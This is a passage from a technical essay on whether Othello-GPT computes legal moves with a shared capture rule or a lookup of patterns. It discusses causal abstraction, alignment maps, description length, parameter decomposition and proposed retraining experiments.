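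| What R2 stands for | Legality should change (45) | Legality should not change (684) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scanning network's second result | 45 | 684 | 100% |
| The lookup's encoding of b and c | 42 | 546 | 81% |
| The lookup's "theirs" signals for b and c | 45 | 582 | 86% |
| A part of the lookup that affects nothing | 0 | 684 | 94% |

The lookup network contains nothing that plays the role of R2, so a score of 81 or 86 per cent can wrongly suggest that model C is roughly right about it. An idle part of the network scores even higher, because most replacements aren't supposed to have any effect. Testing only the pairs in which legality should change would rule out the idle part, but the "theirs" signals would get a perfect score. Researchers testing for a scan need both these pairs and pairs in which legality shouldn't change, and should report the two results separately.

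### Mapping any network to any algorithm

So far, R2 has had to correspond to a set of the network's own variables. Real networks often spread a piece of information over many neurons, so researchers usually first convert a layer's activations into new coordinates, using a function called an alignment map, written $\phi$, which must be reversible. For an interchange intervention, they apply $\phi$ to the base and source activations, copy the coordinates that correspond to R2 from the source to the base, convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$, and let the network continue.

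Researchers can also learn the map $\phi$ with distributed alignment search, which adjusts it until the network's outputs under intervention match those of the simple model as closely as possible. The map is usually a rotation of the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on $\phi$, causal abstraction allows us to map any network to any algorithm. Their theorem has five assumptions:

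- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts and all Othello games are.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to give every variable of the algorithm a place in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that copy values from runs on real inputs, which are the ones that researchers use in practice.

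The proof relies on there being far more real numbers than inputs, which lets us choose a map that stores the whole input in every coordinate. Copying a coordinate from another run creates combinations that never occur when the network runs normally. The map isn't yet defined on these combinations, so we can assign each one to unused activations that make the network give the answer the algorithm requires.

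Such a map would let model C pass as a causal abstraction of a lookup network that meets the assumptions. In the failed example, b was theirs, c was mine, d was empty and we set R2 to true. An unrestricted map can convert this combination into activations that make the network classify the move as legal, and it can fix every other failure the same way. The network still doesn't perform a scan, because the map itself serves as an enormous lookup table of what a scan would do.

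Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting, and their theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data. So they trained flexible maps to see how well they would fit. One task was to decide whether two pairs of items are alike, meaning that the items match in both pairs or in neither. With linear maps, two of the three algorithms they tried became much harder to find in the third layer of a small trained network, but non-linear maps fitted both almost perfectly in every layer. The most complex map reached more than 80 per cent even on an untrained network with random weights.

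Their other task used four Pythia language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The simple algorithm has one inner variable, for the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with all four. With random weights, the alignment was 100 per cent accurate at every size. These experiments go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

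In the matching task, no kind of map succeeded with the third algorithm, which copies the first item to an inner variable. It stayed at around 50 per cent. Further tests suggested that the network contained the item but the map was too small to use it. So the trained maps were much weaker than the one in the proof, but still strong enough to find algorithms in networks that weren't using them.

### An older argument about rocks and walls

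Philosophers had reached a similar result about computation in general. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. A rock is in a slightly different physical state at each moment. If we label those states with the successive states of any automaton, the rock goes through them in the right order. John Searle claimed in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) that the wall behind him was implementing the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

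David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's labels match only the one sequence of states that actually occurred. An implementation must also have the right causal structure, so that it would have moved to the correct next state if it had been in a different one. But Chalmers found that under this condition, any object containing a clock and a dial would still implement every automaton that takes no input. He therefore required that when a computation's state has several parts, each part should correspond to a separate part of the physical system.

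Interchange interventions test Chalmers's first condition by checking what a network would have done if one of its values had been different. The theorem about alignment maps shows that a network can pass all of these tests for an algorithm it doesn't use. Chalmers's requirement of separate parts does more to prevent this. An alignment with separate groups of neurons meets that requirement, but an unrestricted map may not, because it can make every coordinate depend on every neuron in a layer.

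However, allowing only groups of neurons would be too strict. It would exclude Othello-GPT's board representation, because linear probes read the state of a square from a weighted sum of many activations. We need a limit on the map that permits this kind of sum but doesn't let the map itself perform the computation we attribute to the network.

### Limits on the map

The most common limit is to allow only linear maps. Some evidence for this limit comes from the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues studied, which began to solve the names task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map fitted the algorithm almost perfectly from the start of training, while the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

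The researchers find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify the preference. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task too. A strict limit on the maps could also hide real structure, since networks may store some information non-linearly. Researchers risk missing an algorithm the network uses if the maps are too weak, and finding one it doesn't use if they are too strong. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

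Othello-GPT is a favourable case for linear maps, because linear probes recover the board almost perfectly. But the probes worked this well only after researchers changed the labels. If a linear map fails to find R2, the reason may therefore be a poor choice of variable. A linear encoding of the board also doesn't guarantee that an intermediate result like R2 is encoded linearly.

Another option is to allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers who use probes have faced the same problem, since a powerful enough probe can learn a fact for itself. They have tried measuring how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and counting the bits needed to describe it. None of these methods has settled how much extra accuracy justifies a given increase in complexity, and Sutter and colleagues consider the debate unresolved.

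Generalisation is a more practical test. The non-linear map did well on new sentences that used names from the training data, but failed when the names were also new. The result therefore depends on what is held out of training.

In Othello, we could learn a map for R2 from captures of exactly two discs and then test it on other captures along a longer ray. If the map has located a real intermediate result, setting R2 to false should also remove the three-disc capture and leave the one-disc capture alone. In a complete lookup, this intervention would leave the three-disc capture in place if the map had located the two-disc detector, or disturb the one-disc capture if the map had located the encoding of b and c. Either outcome would show that the network has no shared result for R2.

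### Linear maps and spurious pathways

Limiting researchers to linear maps doesn't entirely remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two unrelated directions in a network's activations. One direction separates the inputs into two groups, and moving the activations along the other changes the output. An intervention that links the two directions makes the first appear to control the second.

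Their thought experiment starts with a language model that correctly uses "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add a neuron that registers whether the subject is masculine or feminine but connect it to nothing, so the model's behavior doesn't change. They then choose a direction halfway between the new neuron and the direction that controls the verb. Copying activations along this halfway direction from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man makes "are" more likely. The experiment seems to reveal a rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs, but the model doesn't follow that rule.

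They prove that an invertible linear map can do this under fairly mild conditions. The two groups of inputs must be compact enough and clearly separated along one direction, and a large enough shift along a second direction must reliably change the output. The map then turns the difference between the groups towards the second direction and stretches it until it is large enough to change the output. A similar theorem holds for rotations, under stricter conditions.

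The problem also occurs in real models. In Pythia-1B, the researchers found an alignment for the absurd rule about gender and verbs, using a rotation followed by an adjustment of only two coordinates. Their other example is a more plausible rule, carrying a one in addition. Llama-3.1-8B correctly completes 27 + 64 as 91. If we replace the carry in this sum with the carry from 18 + 11, which is zero, the answer should become 81. No variable that worked like this had been found with rotations alone, but the researchers found one with the slightly more flexible maps.

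The researchers then examined the two coordinates that the map had found. One diagonal separated problems with a carry from those without, and the answer changed along the other. In a comparison case, where the subject's grammatical number really controls the verb's, the inputs already lay in the regions of their correct outputs. Removing the two carry coordinates lowered addition accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing two random coordinates left it at 99.12 per cent on average. This is strong evidence that the model didn't need the carry coordinates, but not proof that they were idle, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

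Of the Othello variables, K in model B is the most vulnerable to this mistake. Suppose one direction in Othello-GPT separates boards with a capture to the left from boards without one, and another only raises the probability of the move. A linear map could combine them, and K would appear to control legality even if the network never used the first direction. This mistake should be harder to make with R2. In model C, setting R2 to true creates a capture only if d is mine, so a direction that always raises the move's probability would give the wrong result whenever d is empty. This is another reason to test many pairs in which the simple model predicts no change.

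The carry experiment also suggests a check that doesn't depend on the alignment's score. If R2 is a real step in a scan, removing it should damage every capture of two or more discs on that ray. If the network still finds those captures, either it has another way to find them or the alignment was spurious.

### Models that fit some of the inputs

A low score may also mean that the simple model is right about some inputs and wrong about others. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an alignment in which 70 per cent of interventions succeed is mostly correct or completely misleading.

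They trained the small language model GPT-2 to add three numbers from 1 to 10, and tested simple models that represented different stages of the sum. Each had an inner variable that held a single number, the sum of two of the numbers, or the complete total. Up to layer 4, the single-number models fitted well, so the network had not yet started adding. By layer 11, only the model with the complete total still fitted. In between, every model of a partial stage correctly predicted the effects of only some interventions.

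The model with the complete total was a perfect fit in every layer. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model, because it doesn't describe how the network reaches the total. On a single ray, model B is trivial in the same way. Its only inner variable is the answer, so it will fit almost any network that gets the answer right.

Pîslar and colleagues described the layers in between by assigning different inputs to different simple models and leaving the rest to the trivial one. They first set a minimum interchange intervention accuracy, then looked for the largest groups of inputs on which each model reached it. The share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model, which they call the strength of a hypothesis, measures how much the combination explains. This share usually falls as the required accuracy rises.

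In a second task, with 64 logical expressions, single models covered at most about half of the inputs when every intervention had to succeed, while two combinations of models covered 75 and 88 per cent. When only 80 per cent of interventions had to succeed, every model, single or combined, covered all the inputs. That standard is too loose to choose between algorithms. Model C would also pass it on the lookup network, with its score of 81 per cent for R2 in the table above.

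A combined model might fit Othello-GPT if, as Singh and colleagues suspect, the network shares more computation for squares near the centre. It could use model C for those squares and model A for the others, and the answer to "lookup or rule?" would then depend on the part of the board.

But the division of inputs needs a limit for the same reason that the alignment map does. If every board could have its own group, no interventions between different boards would be tested, and any collection of models would fit. Pîslar and colleagues reduce this risk by using only a few models and looking for large groups, but their method selects the inputs that happen to fit without explaining what those inputs have in common. A division between central and outer squares would be more convincing, because researchers could state it in advance and test it on boards that weren't used to choose it.

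## Is the rule a shorter description than a complete lookup?

One way to tell a rule from a lookup is by length. The capture rule fits in a sentence, while the list of capture patterns has 1,036 entries. To compare them properly, we need their description lengths, meaning the number of bits it takes to state each one in a fixed language. One bit answers a yes-or-no question, so naming one of the 64 squares takes 6 bits.

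The result depends on how well we write the description. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 take a million bits to write out, but a one-line program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list of results. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object $x$ is the length of the shortest program that produces it:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}$$

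Here $U$ is the programming language and $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$ in bits. No general method can find the shortest program, so we write a program and use its length as an upper bound on the complexity.

We could describe Othello-GPT's function from boards to legal moves, the mechanism that computes this function, or the 25 million weights in which training stored the mechanism. A short description of one may tell us very little about the others.

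### One function, one shortest program

The longest sensible way to write the list is to record a whole board for each capture pattern, with every square marked as empty, mine, theirs or "anything". Each square takes 2 bits, so each 64-square board takes 128 bits and the list of 1,036 patterns takes 1,036 × 128 = 132,608 bits.

Most of those bits describe squares that can hold anything. It is shorter to name only the square, the direction and the number of trapped discs, which takes 6 + 3 + 3 = 12 bits per pattern. Shorter still, we can go through all 3,072 combinations of square, direction and length in a fixed order and write 1 for each combination that fits on the board and 0 for each that doesn't. But we don't need to store even this, because a program can work out which combinations fit. The following Python program prints the list in its longest form:

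```
R=range(8)
for r in R:
 for c in R:
  for a in(-1,0,1):
   for b in(-1,0,1):
    for n in range(1,7):
     if(a or b)and r+a*(n+1)in R and c+b*(n+1)in R:
      g=['?']*64
      for k,x in enumerate('.'+'T'*n+'M'):g[8*(r+a*k)+c+b*k]=x
      print(''.join(g))
```

The letters `r` and `c` stand for the row and column of the move, `a` and `b` for the direction, and `n` for the number of trapped discs. In the output, a dot is an empty square, T is theirs, M is mine and a question mark is anything. The program has about 260 characters, or roughly 2,100 bits:

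| Way of writing the list | Bits |
|---|---|
| A whole board for each pattern | 132,608 |
| Square, direction and length for each pattern | 12,432 |
| One bit for each possible combination | 3,072 |
| A program that prints it | about 2,100 |

(The two middle rows leave out the instructions for reading the code, which would add to their length.)

A program that applies the capture rule to a given board needs nearly the same loops as one that prints the list of 1,036 patterns, and would be about as long. Another short program could find legal moves by comparing the board with each entry in the list. So the list is long only when we write it out.

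In any given language, the Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. That length is the same whether a network finds the legal moves with a shared procedure or with 1,036 detectors, so by this measure the rule is no shorter than a complete lookup.

### Why gaps make a lookup longer

The looser of the two searches for pattern detectors in Othello-GPT covered 939 patterns and missed 97. Suppose a lookup contained only those 939. Written out as whole boards, it would take 120,192 bits, which is 12,416 fewer than the complete list. But its shortest description would usually be longer, because a program would have to generate the complete list and then leave out the right 97 entries. Specifying which ones takes

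$$\log_2 \binom{1036}{97} \approx 460 \text{ bits.}$$

The stricter search missed 257 patterns, and listing those gaps would take about 830 bits.

These figures assume that the gaps follow no pattern. If a lookup lacked only the captures of six discs, its description would be no longer than that of the complete one, since we would only change `range(1,7)` to `range(1,6)` in the program. If the 97 gaps included all 76 patterns for the centre squares, one extra condition would cover those, and specifying the other 21 would take about 140 bits. Training could well leave regular gaps like these, because some kinds of capture rarely occur in games. So a lookup can have a short description and still be incomplete.

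We can similarly describe a network that makes scattered mistakes as the capture rule plus a list of exceptions. Othello-GPT misjudged about one in 20,000 of the positions that Singh and colleagues tested. At that rate it would fail in about 50 of a million positions, and specifying which 50 would take about 780 bits. If missing capture patterns caused the failures, a list of those patterns could replace the list of positions and would also cover another million positions. If an occasional wrong disc in the board representation caused them, the list of exceptions might keep growing as we tested more positions.

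A complete lookup computes the same function as the rule, so the shortest description of that function is the same for both. Any remaining difference is in the mechanism, and depends on whether the same parts handle many captures.

### Can a different language reverse the comparison?

These lengths depend on Python. We could invent a language in which a single character prints the lookup with 97 gaps and the capture rule takes several pages, which would make the incomplete lookup the shorter description.

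The standard reply is the invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin reached independently in the 1960s. For any two general-purpose languages $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c_{UV}$ such that, for every object $x$,

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c_{UV}.$$

To prove it, we write an interpreter for $V$ in $U$ and put it in front of any program written in $V$. The combined program produces the same object and is longer only by the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on the object. The same argument works in the other direction.

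This reply is weaker than it sounds for a game as small as Othello, because an interpreter can easily be much longer than 460 bits, or even 2,100. The theorem therefore allows the order to change from one language to another. The reply is stronger for larger boards. On a 16 by 16 board, a lookup with the same share of random gaps would need about 4,800 extra bits, while the program for the complete list would hardly change. On a large enough board, the gaps would take more bits than any fixed interpreter. The invented language also seems to hide the extra bits rather than avoid them, because anyone who defines it has to specify the 97 gaps.

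The rule and the complete lookup are the same function, so they have the same Kolmogorov complexity in every language. The objection therefore doesn't apply to comparing them.

### Short descriptions of the weights

At 16 bits each, Othello-GPT's weights take about 400 million bits, roughly 3,000 times as many as the full list of patterns. They may still have a short description. The training games consisted of random legal moves, which a program can generate from a fixed seed. A program that generated the games and then trained the network would reproduce the weights, as long as every step was exactly repeatable. That program would include the capture rule, because it needs the rule to generate legal moves.

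This description wouldn't help us understand the network. It specifies how the weights came about and would be equally short whether training had produced a lookup or a shared procedure.

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, asks for a short description of something the program actually carries out. Seiller defines an algorithm as a diagram of states joined by arrows, with each arrow labelled with an operation, such as "take the remainder". A program implements the algorithm if we can build the program by replacing every label with a smaller program for that operation.

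On this definition, one program can implement several algorithms. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers repeatedly takes remainders, and a more detailed version finds each remainder by repeated subtraction. Every program that implements the detailed version also implements the general one, but a program that finds remainders another way implements only the general one.

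A program of size $n$ has a succinct algorithm if it implements an algorithm of size at most $f(n)$, where $f(n)/n$ approaches zero as $n$ grows. Seiller argues that the share of programs with a succinct algorithm also approaches zero, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long programs. For example, there are $2^{100}$ strings of 100 bits but fewer than $2^{51}$ descriptions of 50 bits or less, so fewer than one string in 500 trillion can be described in half its length or less. Seiller concludes that we shouldn't expect generic settings of a neural network's weights to have succinct algorithms, and that having one would be a strong form of explainability.

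The counting argument is sound, but training doesn't choose weights at random from all possible settings. If a short program can reproduce Othello-GPT's weights, those weights are a rare exception among strings of 400 million bits. The proposition therefore gives little reason to expect either a lookup or a shared procedure in this network.

Seiller's definition separates a lookup from a loop. Replacing the labels in an algorithm's diagram leaves any loop in place. A flat list of 1,036 checks has no loop, so it doesn't implement the looping version of the capture rule, even though a short program can print the list. But an unrolled scan, which reuses intermediate results, has no loop either, so the definition excludes it too. The definition is therefore too strict for a network of fixed depth.

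The definition is also too loose. Any program that finds legal moves implements an algorithm with a single arrow labelled "find the legal moves", because the whole program can replace the label. Seiller's link to Kolmogorov complexity avoids this by assuming a fixed procedure that turns the algorithm back into the program. The shortest possible length of the algorithm then depends on which operations that procedure supplies, so the choice of language matters again.

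An interpretation also has to depend on the weights. "Eight rounds of processing" correctly describes Othello-GPT, but also an untrained copy. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) call such descriptions generic in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, and reserve "specific" for an algorithm we can relate to the particular trained weights.

### Counting the parts of a mechanism

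Kolmogorov complexity doesn't distinguish the two mechanisms if both are perfectly regular. Suppose a lookup used the same design for all 1,036 detectors and changed only the squares. A short program could print its complete wiring diagram, just as one can print the list of patterns. A measure of reuse must count the parts in the network, so that a thousand copies count as a thousand parts. If we count the tests each mechanism performs on squares, the unrolled scan is smaller than the complete lookup.

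*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduces attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method that searches for a network's parts by minimising description length. The paper points out that describing a network neuron by neuron is perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long. The method splits the weights into components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input.

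For a given input, the description lists the components in use. Its ideal length is

$$\sum_{c \text{ in use}} \big(\log_2 C + \alpha \, r_c\big),$$

where $C$ is the total number of components. Naming a component takes $\log_2 C$ bits. The rank $r_c$ counts the independent directions that the component uses, added up over the network's weight matrices, and $\alpha$ is the number of bits for recording the influence of each one.

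Merging two parts into one component saves a name but means recording both whenever either is in use. Suppose two parts of rank one are in use equally often, and let $q$ be the share of one part's inputs on which the network also uses the other. If we ignore the small change in $C$, merging shortens the description when

$$q > \frac{2\alpha}{\log_2 C + 2\alpha}.$$

With 1,024 components, $\log_2 C$ is 10. The parts should then merge if $q$ is above 17 per cent when $\alpha$ is 1, 67 per cent when $\alpha$ is 10, and 95 per cent when $\alpha$ is 100. Braun and colleagues describe $\alpha$ as a setting that controls the resolution of the decomposition. So the number of components a researcher finds depends partly on the choice of $\alpha$, and the invariance theorem doesn't remove this dependence.

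### Why a shared procedure can look longer

Some results for Othello don't depend on $\alpha$. Two captures of different lengths along the same ray can't be on the board at the same time. So in a complete lookup, $q$ is zero for the six detectors for captures along the top row from A1, and merging them never shortens the description. But in a scan, an intermediate result such as "the first two squares are theirs" would appear as a component that the network needs for several different captures.

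However, the formula can make the scan look worse. To find a capture of three discs, the lookup uses one detector. The scan uses three parts: the result for a run of two, the result for a run of three, and the final check for the player's own disc. If these remain separate components, the scan's description for that board is about three times as long. The comparison depends on what we count:

| What we count | Complete lookup | Unrolled scan |
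|---|---|---|
| Shortest program for the function | Same | Same |
| Questions about squares in the whole mechanism | 3,612 | 2,072 |
| Parts used for one capture of three discs | 1 | 3 |

A shared procedure needs fewer entries than a lookup but takes more steps for each answer. Either could count as shorter, so anyone who prefers the shortest mechanism has to say whether that means the whole mechanism or only the part used on a typical board.

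### From toy networks to a language model

The formula alone doesn't ensure that the components are real. Braun and colleagues point out that we could take a set of specialised networks unrelated to the original, and add one more component to make up the difference between their sum and the original weights. The components would then add up correctly, and each input would need only one specialised network. To exclude such solutions, they require that we can remove the unused components partly or completely, in any combination, without changing the output.

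The researchers tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. In three of these tests, it recovered the mechanisms with small errors. It had more difficulty with a network they built by hand to compute four wavy functions, each with its own ten neurons, usually spread over more than one layer. The components mostly matched the four functions, but some weights ended up in the wrong place. The researchers say that they picked this example from many runs and that small changes to the settings changed the results a lot.

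In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) call the earlier method impractical because it requires a lot of computation and is sensitive to such settings. Their version tests components by removing them in random combinations, and it worked on slightly larger networks.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They also searched for the combinations of removals that would do the most damage. The result had about 10,000 working rank-one components, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text.

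That is only 2.1 per cent of the components, but a complete lookup of capture patterns would also use only a few of its detectors on any board, so the low figure is not evidence against a lookup. To find shared steps, researchers have to take each component and check what the inputs that need it have in common. Bushnaq and colleagues found that many components respond to recognisable categories of text, and that components in the attention layers often span several attention heads. A search that examined one neuron or head at a time could miss a shared step that spans several.

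The decomposition is far from exact. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the components that seemed necessary, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. They also searched for damaging ways to remove components that were supposed to be unnecessary. A brief search changed the model's predictions moderately, but a search 16 times as long made them almost unrelated to the original's. They think they can improve on this but don't aim for perfect robustness. Many supposedly inactive parts have tiny effects, and including them all would make the description much longer for little gain in ordinary cases.

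### Shared factors in the board representation

Researchers have measured one kind of sharing in Othello-GPT. An ordinary linear probe learns a separate direction of 512 numbers for each of the three states of each of the 64 squares, for a total of 64 × 3 × 512 = 98,304 parameters. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* describes a probe that builds these directions from separate factors for squares and colours (counting "empty" as a colour).

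The probe first converts the network's activations into a table $B$ with 52 rows and 2 columns. It then scores how well colour $c$ fits square $s$ as

$$\text{score}(s,c) = r_s^{\top} B f_c,$$

where $r_s$ is a list of 52 numbers for the square and $f_c$ is a list of two numbers for the colour. Every square uses the same three colour lists. The squares take 3,328 parameters, the colours 6 and the conversion 53,248, which makes 56,582 in total. The probe is still 99 per cent accurate. A standard compression of the ordinary probe to the same size, without separate factors for squares and colours, reached only 85 per cent.

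Some of the saving comes from dropping a redundant direction rather than from sharing between squares. A probe picks the colour with the highest score, so only the differences between the three scores matter, and two directions per square are enough to compute them. Dropping the redundant direction would cut the ordinary probe to 65,536 parameters, and the factored probe is about 14 per cent smaller than that.

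The factors also reflect the layout of the board. About 60 per cent of the squares with the most similar lists are neighbours on the board, and most of the others are on the same row, column or diagonal. Two control probes, one of them trained on random codes for real boards, showed this much less clearly. When the researchers used the factors to change the colour of one or more squares in the activations, the network's predictions almost exactly matched the legal moves on the altered board.

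But these results concern the board representation. A complete lookup and a scan would both use it, so changing a colour in it would change the legal moves in either network. The factors could make a shared procedure easier to build, because opposing discs on different squares would produce related signals, as Davies's causal systematicity requires. However, a thousand separate detectors could read the same signals. The researchers don't claim that Othello-GPT itself computes with these factors, and they did not study how it uses the board to find captures.

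### Shorter proofs

A proof that a network works can also show how much structure we have found in it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were 99.92 per cent accurate on average. They attended much more to larger numbers and copied the number with the most attention.

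The researchers then wrote computer-assisted proofs that each network reaches at least a certain accuracy. They measured the length of a proof by the amount of computation it needs:

| Proof | What it relies on | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Running all 16.8 million inputs | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Intermediate | Splitting the network into separate paths | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
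| Most compact type | Nearly all of the explanation above | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The intermediate proof needs about four million times less computation than brute force, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. The researchers also counted how many numbers each proof leaves unexplained and found that shorter proofs tend to leave fewer, a correlation they call suggestive. But the shortest proofs guarantee much less because they replace parts of the network with simpler approximations.

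By this measure, a complete lookup is much closer to a shared procedure than to a black box. To prove that it works for any correctly represented board, we could check 1,036 detectors and the step that combines them, instead of up to $3.4 \times 10^{30}$ boards. A network that applied 48 detectors with the same weights at every square would need only 48 such checks. But in Othello-GPT, even an unrolled scan would probably have different weights for each square, so a proof would have to check each copy.

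Small errors are a more serious obstacle. Gross and colleagues found that a proof often has to assume that errors combine in the worst possible way, even when they are harmless in practice. Suppose each of the 1,036 detectors could shift a move's score by up to 0.01 when it should have no effect. The shifts might mostly cancel on real boards, but unless we could explain why, a proof would have to allow for a total shift of about 10. A shared step could reduce the number of separate errors, but any error in it would affect every capture that depends on it.

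## What happens when the mechanism is edited or the rule is changed?

A deliberate change to a shared step should affect as many cases as an error in it would. A complete lookup and a shared procedure should therefore react differently if we keep the input games ordinary but change the network or the rule it has to follow. These differences are counterfactual, meaning they concern what would happen if we made such a change. Evans compared speakers this way, by asking which sentences they would learn or lose together.

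### Damage, correction and relearning

The simplest alteration is damage to one component. If the detector for one trapped disc to the left of E3 fails, a complete lookup loses only that capture. If the network instead uses one component for all one-disc captures to the left, the same failure removes 48 captures, one for each square with at least two squares to its left.

Corrections spread in the same way. Suppose the detector at E3 wrongly requires E4 to be empty as well. In a lookup, correcting that detector fixes errors only at E3. A shared component with a similar fault would cause errors all over the board, and one correction would remove them all.

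We can also change the rule instead of the mechanism. Suppose a line now captures only if it traps at least two discs. A program with a loop needs one new condition on the length of the run, but a complete lookup has to disable the detectors for all 336 one-disc patterns, or 304 if we ignore the centre squares, where nobody plays.

For the designs between these extremes, the effects depend on what each component covers:

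| What one component covers | Patterns lost if the component for "E3, left, one disc" fails | Components to change for the two-disc rule |
|---|---|---|
| One square, one direction and one length | 1 | 336 |
| All lengths, for one square and one direction | 3 | 336 |
| All directions, for one square and one length | 8 | 64 |
| All directions and lengths, for one square | 17 | 64 |
| All squares, for one direction and one length | 48 | 8 |
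| All squares and lengths, for one direction | 168 | 8 |
| All squares and directions, for one length | 336 | 1 |
| All squares, directions and lengths | 1,036 | 1 |

The two-disc rule requires 336 changes in each of the top two rows, so it can't distinguish a complete lookup from an unrolled scan, a network with its own scan on every ray. A rule that let the disc next to the move be either colour would distinguish them. All 1,036 detectors in a lookup check that disc, so all of them would have to change. An unrolled scan checks it once per ray and would need only 336 changes.

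We can't predict how long retraining would take from the number of changes. Ordinary games contain one-disc captures all over the board, and training can adjust hundreds of detectors at once, so a lookup might learn the two-disc rule about as fast as a shared procedure. A more informative test is to leave some captures out of the retraining and check whether the model applies the new rule to them anyway.

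### Retraining half the board

Researchers could retrain Othello-GPT on the two-disc rule for half the squares and test it on the other half. Colouring the board like a chessboard gives a fair split because each colour has 30 playable squares, including two corners.

No game could start under the new rule, because each of Black's four opening moves traps only one disc. So retraining would have to use ordinary games, with ordinary flips, and change only which next moves count as correct.

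Changes in the network's probabilities can also be misleading, because the probabilities must add up to one. If retraining makes one-disc moves on dark squares less likely, every move on a light square becomes more likely, even if its raw score (the number the network converts into a probability) stays the same. Researchers should therefore use raw scores rather than probabilities. On the light squares, they can compare moves that trap only one disc with moves that trap more.

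If one component handles one-disc captures on every square, the scores of one-disc moves should fall on the light squares too, while the scores of longer captures should not change. In a complete lookup, the detectors for light squares would receive no training on the new rule, so the scores of both kinds of move should stay the same there. Othello-GPT might also fall between these two cases. If it shares more computation near the centre, as Singh and colleagues suspect, the new rule should transfer better between central squares than between edge squares.

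Other splits would test for other kinds of sharing. A network with one component per square, covering all directions, would fail the chessboard test. But if researchers retrained it only on captures along rows and columns, the change should carry over to the diagonals. To look for a scan, they could retrain a network on the rule that lets the neighbouring disc be either colour, using captures of up to three discs, and then test it on longer ones.

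If the two-disc rule did carry over to the light squares, a critic could argue that retraining had changed the board representation, which both kinds of network share. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* makes this a reasonable worry, since a small change to the common factors it describes would affect many squares. Researchers could address it by retraining with layers 0 to 4 frozen, since the network builds its board representation there. They could also retrain a network built as a lookup to see how much carries over without a shared capture check.

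A quicker version of the test would edit the activations without changing the weights. Cao and colleagues trained linear probes on Othello-GPT's activations to distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and to identify which rule an illegal move breaks. One of the probe directions represents moves that trap nothing, anywhere on the board. They haven't tested whether the network uses these directions, and they suggest pushing the activations along them as future work. If pushing along a direction learned from the dark squares also changed which moves the network predicts as legal on the light ones, that would be evidence of a shared signal.

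Nobody appears to have published the half-board experiment. The closest studies train or retrain Othello networks under other changes.

### One game in two languages

In *mOthello*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) trained networks like Othello-GPT on games written in two or more artificial languages, which have different words for the same squares. When two languages had no words in common, the networks didn't develop a shared board representation. In the simplest pair, a probe trained on one language got 53 per cent of squares right in the other, but 97 per cent when the languages had four words in common.

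The next experiment tested whether learning carries over between languages. Networks were first trained on games that all began with the same three moves, which left room for improvement, and then retrained on games with any opening, but in one language only. With eight shared words, both languages used the same board representation. Even so, after retraining in one language, the network was less accurate at finding legal moves in the other. Learning carried over only when the network had to answer in a single common language, whichever language it was reading.

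Othello-GPT has a separate output token for each square, so retraining might change only how the network scores the dark squares. The two-disc rule could then fail to carry over to the light squares even if the network uses the same component to find captures on both colours. Hua and colleagues changed the openings, not the rule, so their result doesn't favour a lookup, but it does mean that the two-disc rule failing to carry over would be weak evidence for one.

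### Networks that learn two sets of rules

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, did change the rules. They trained networks with Othello-GPT's design on four games:

| Game | When a move is legal | What happens to trapped discs | Words for squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | It captures | All of them flip | Usual |
| NoMidFlip | It captures | Only the outermost two flip | Usual |
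| DelFlank | It is next to one of the player's own discs | They disappear | Usual |
| Iago | It captures | All of them flip | Scrambled |

Some networks learned one game from 20 million sequences, and others learned two games from 40 million. In the two-game networks, the researchers used a probe trained on one game to change a disc in the board representation while the network was processing the other game. This steered the network's predictions nearly as well as using the other game's own probe, even for Classic and DelFlank, where the two probes' directions were only moderately similar.

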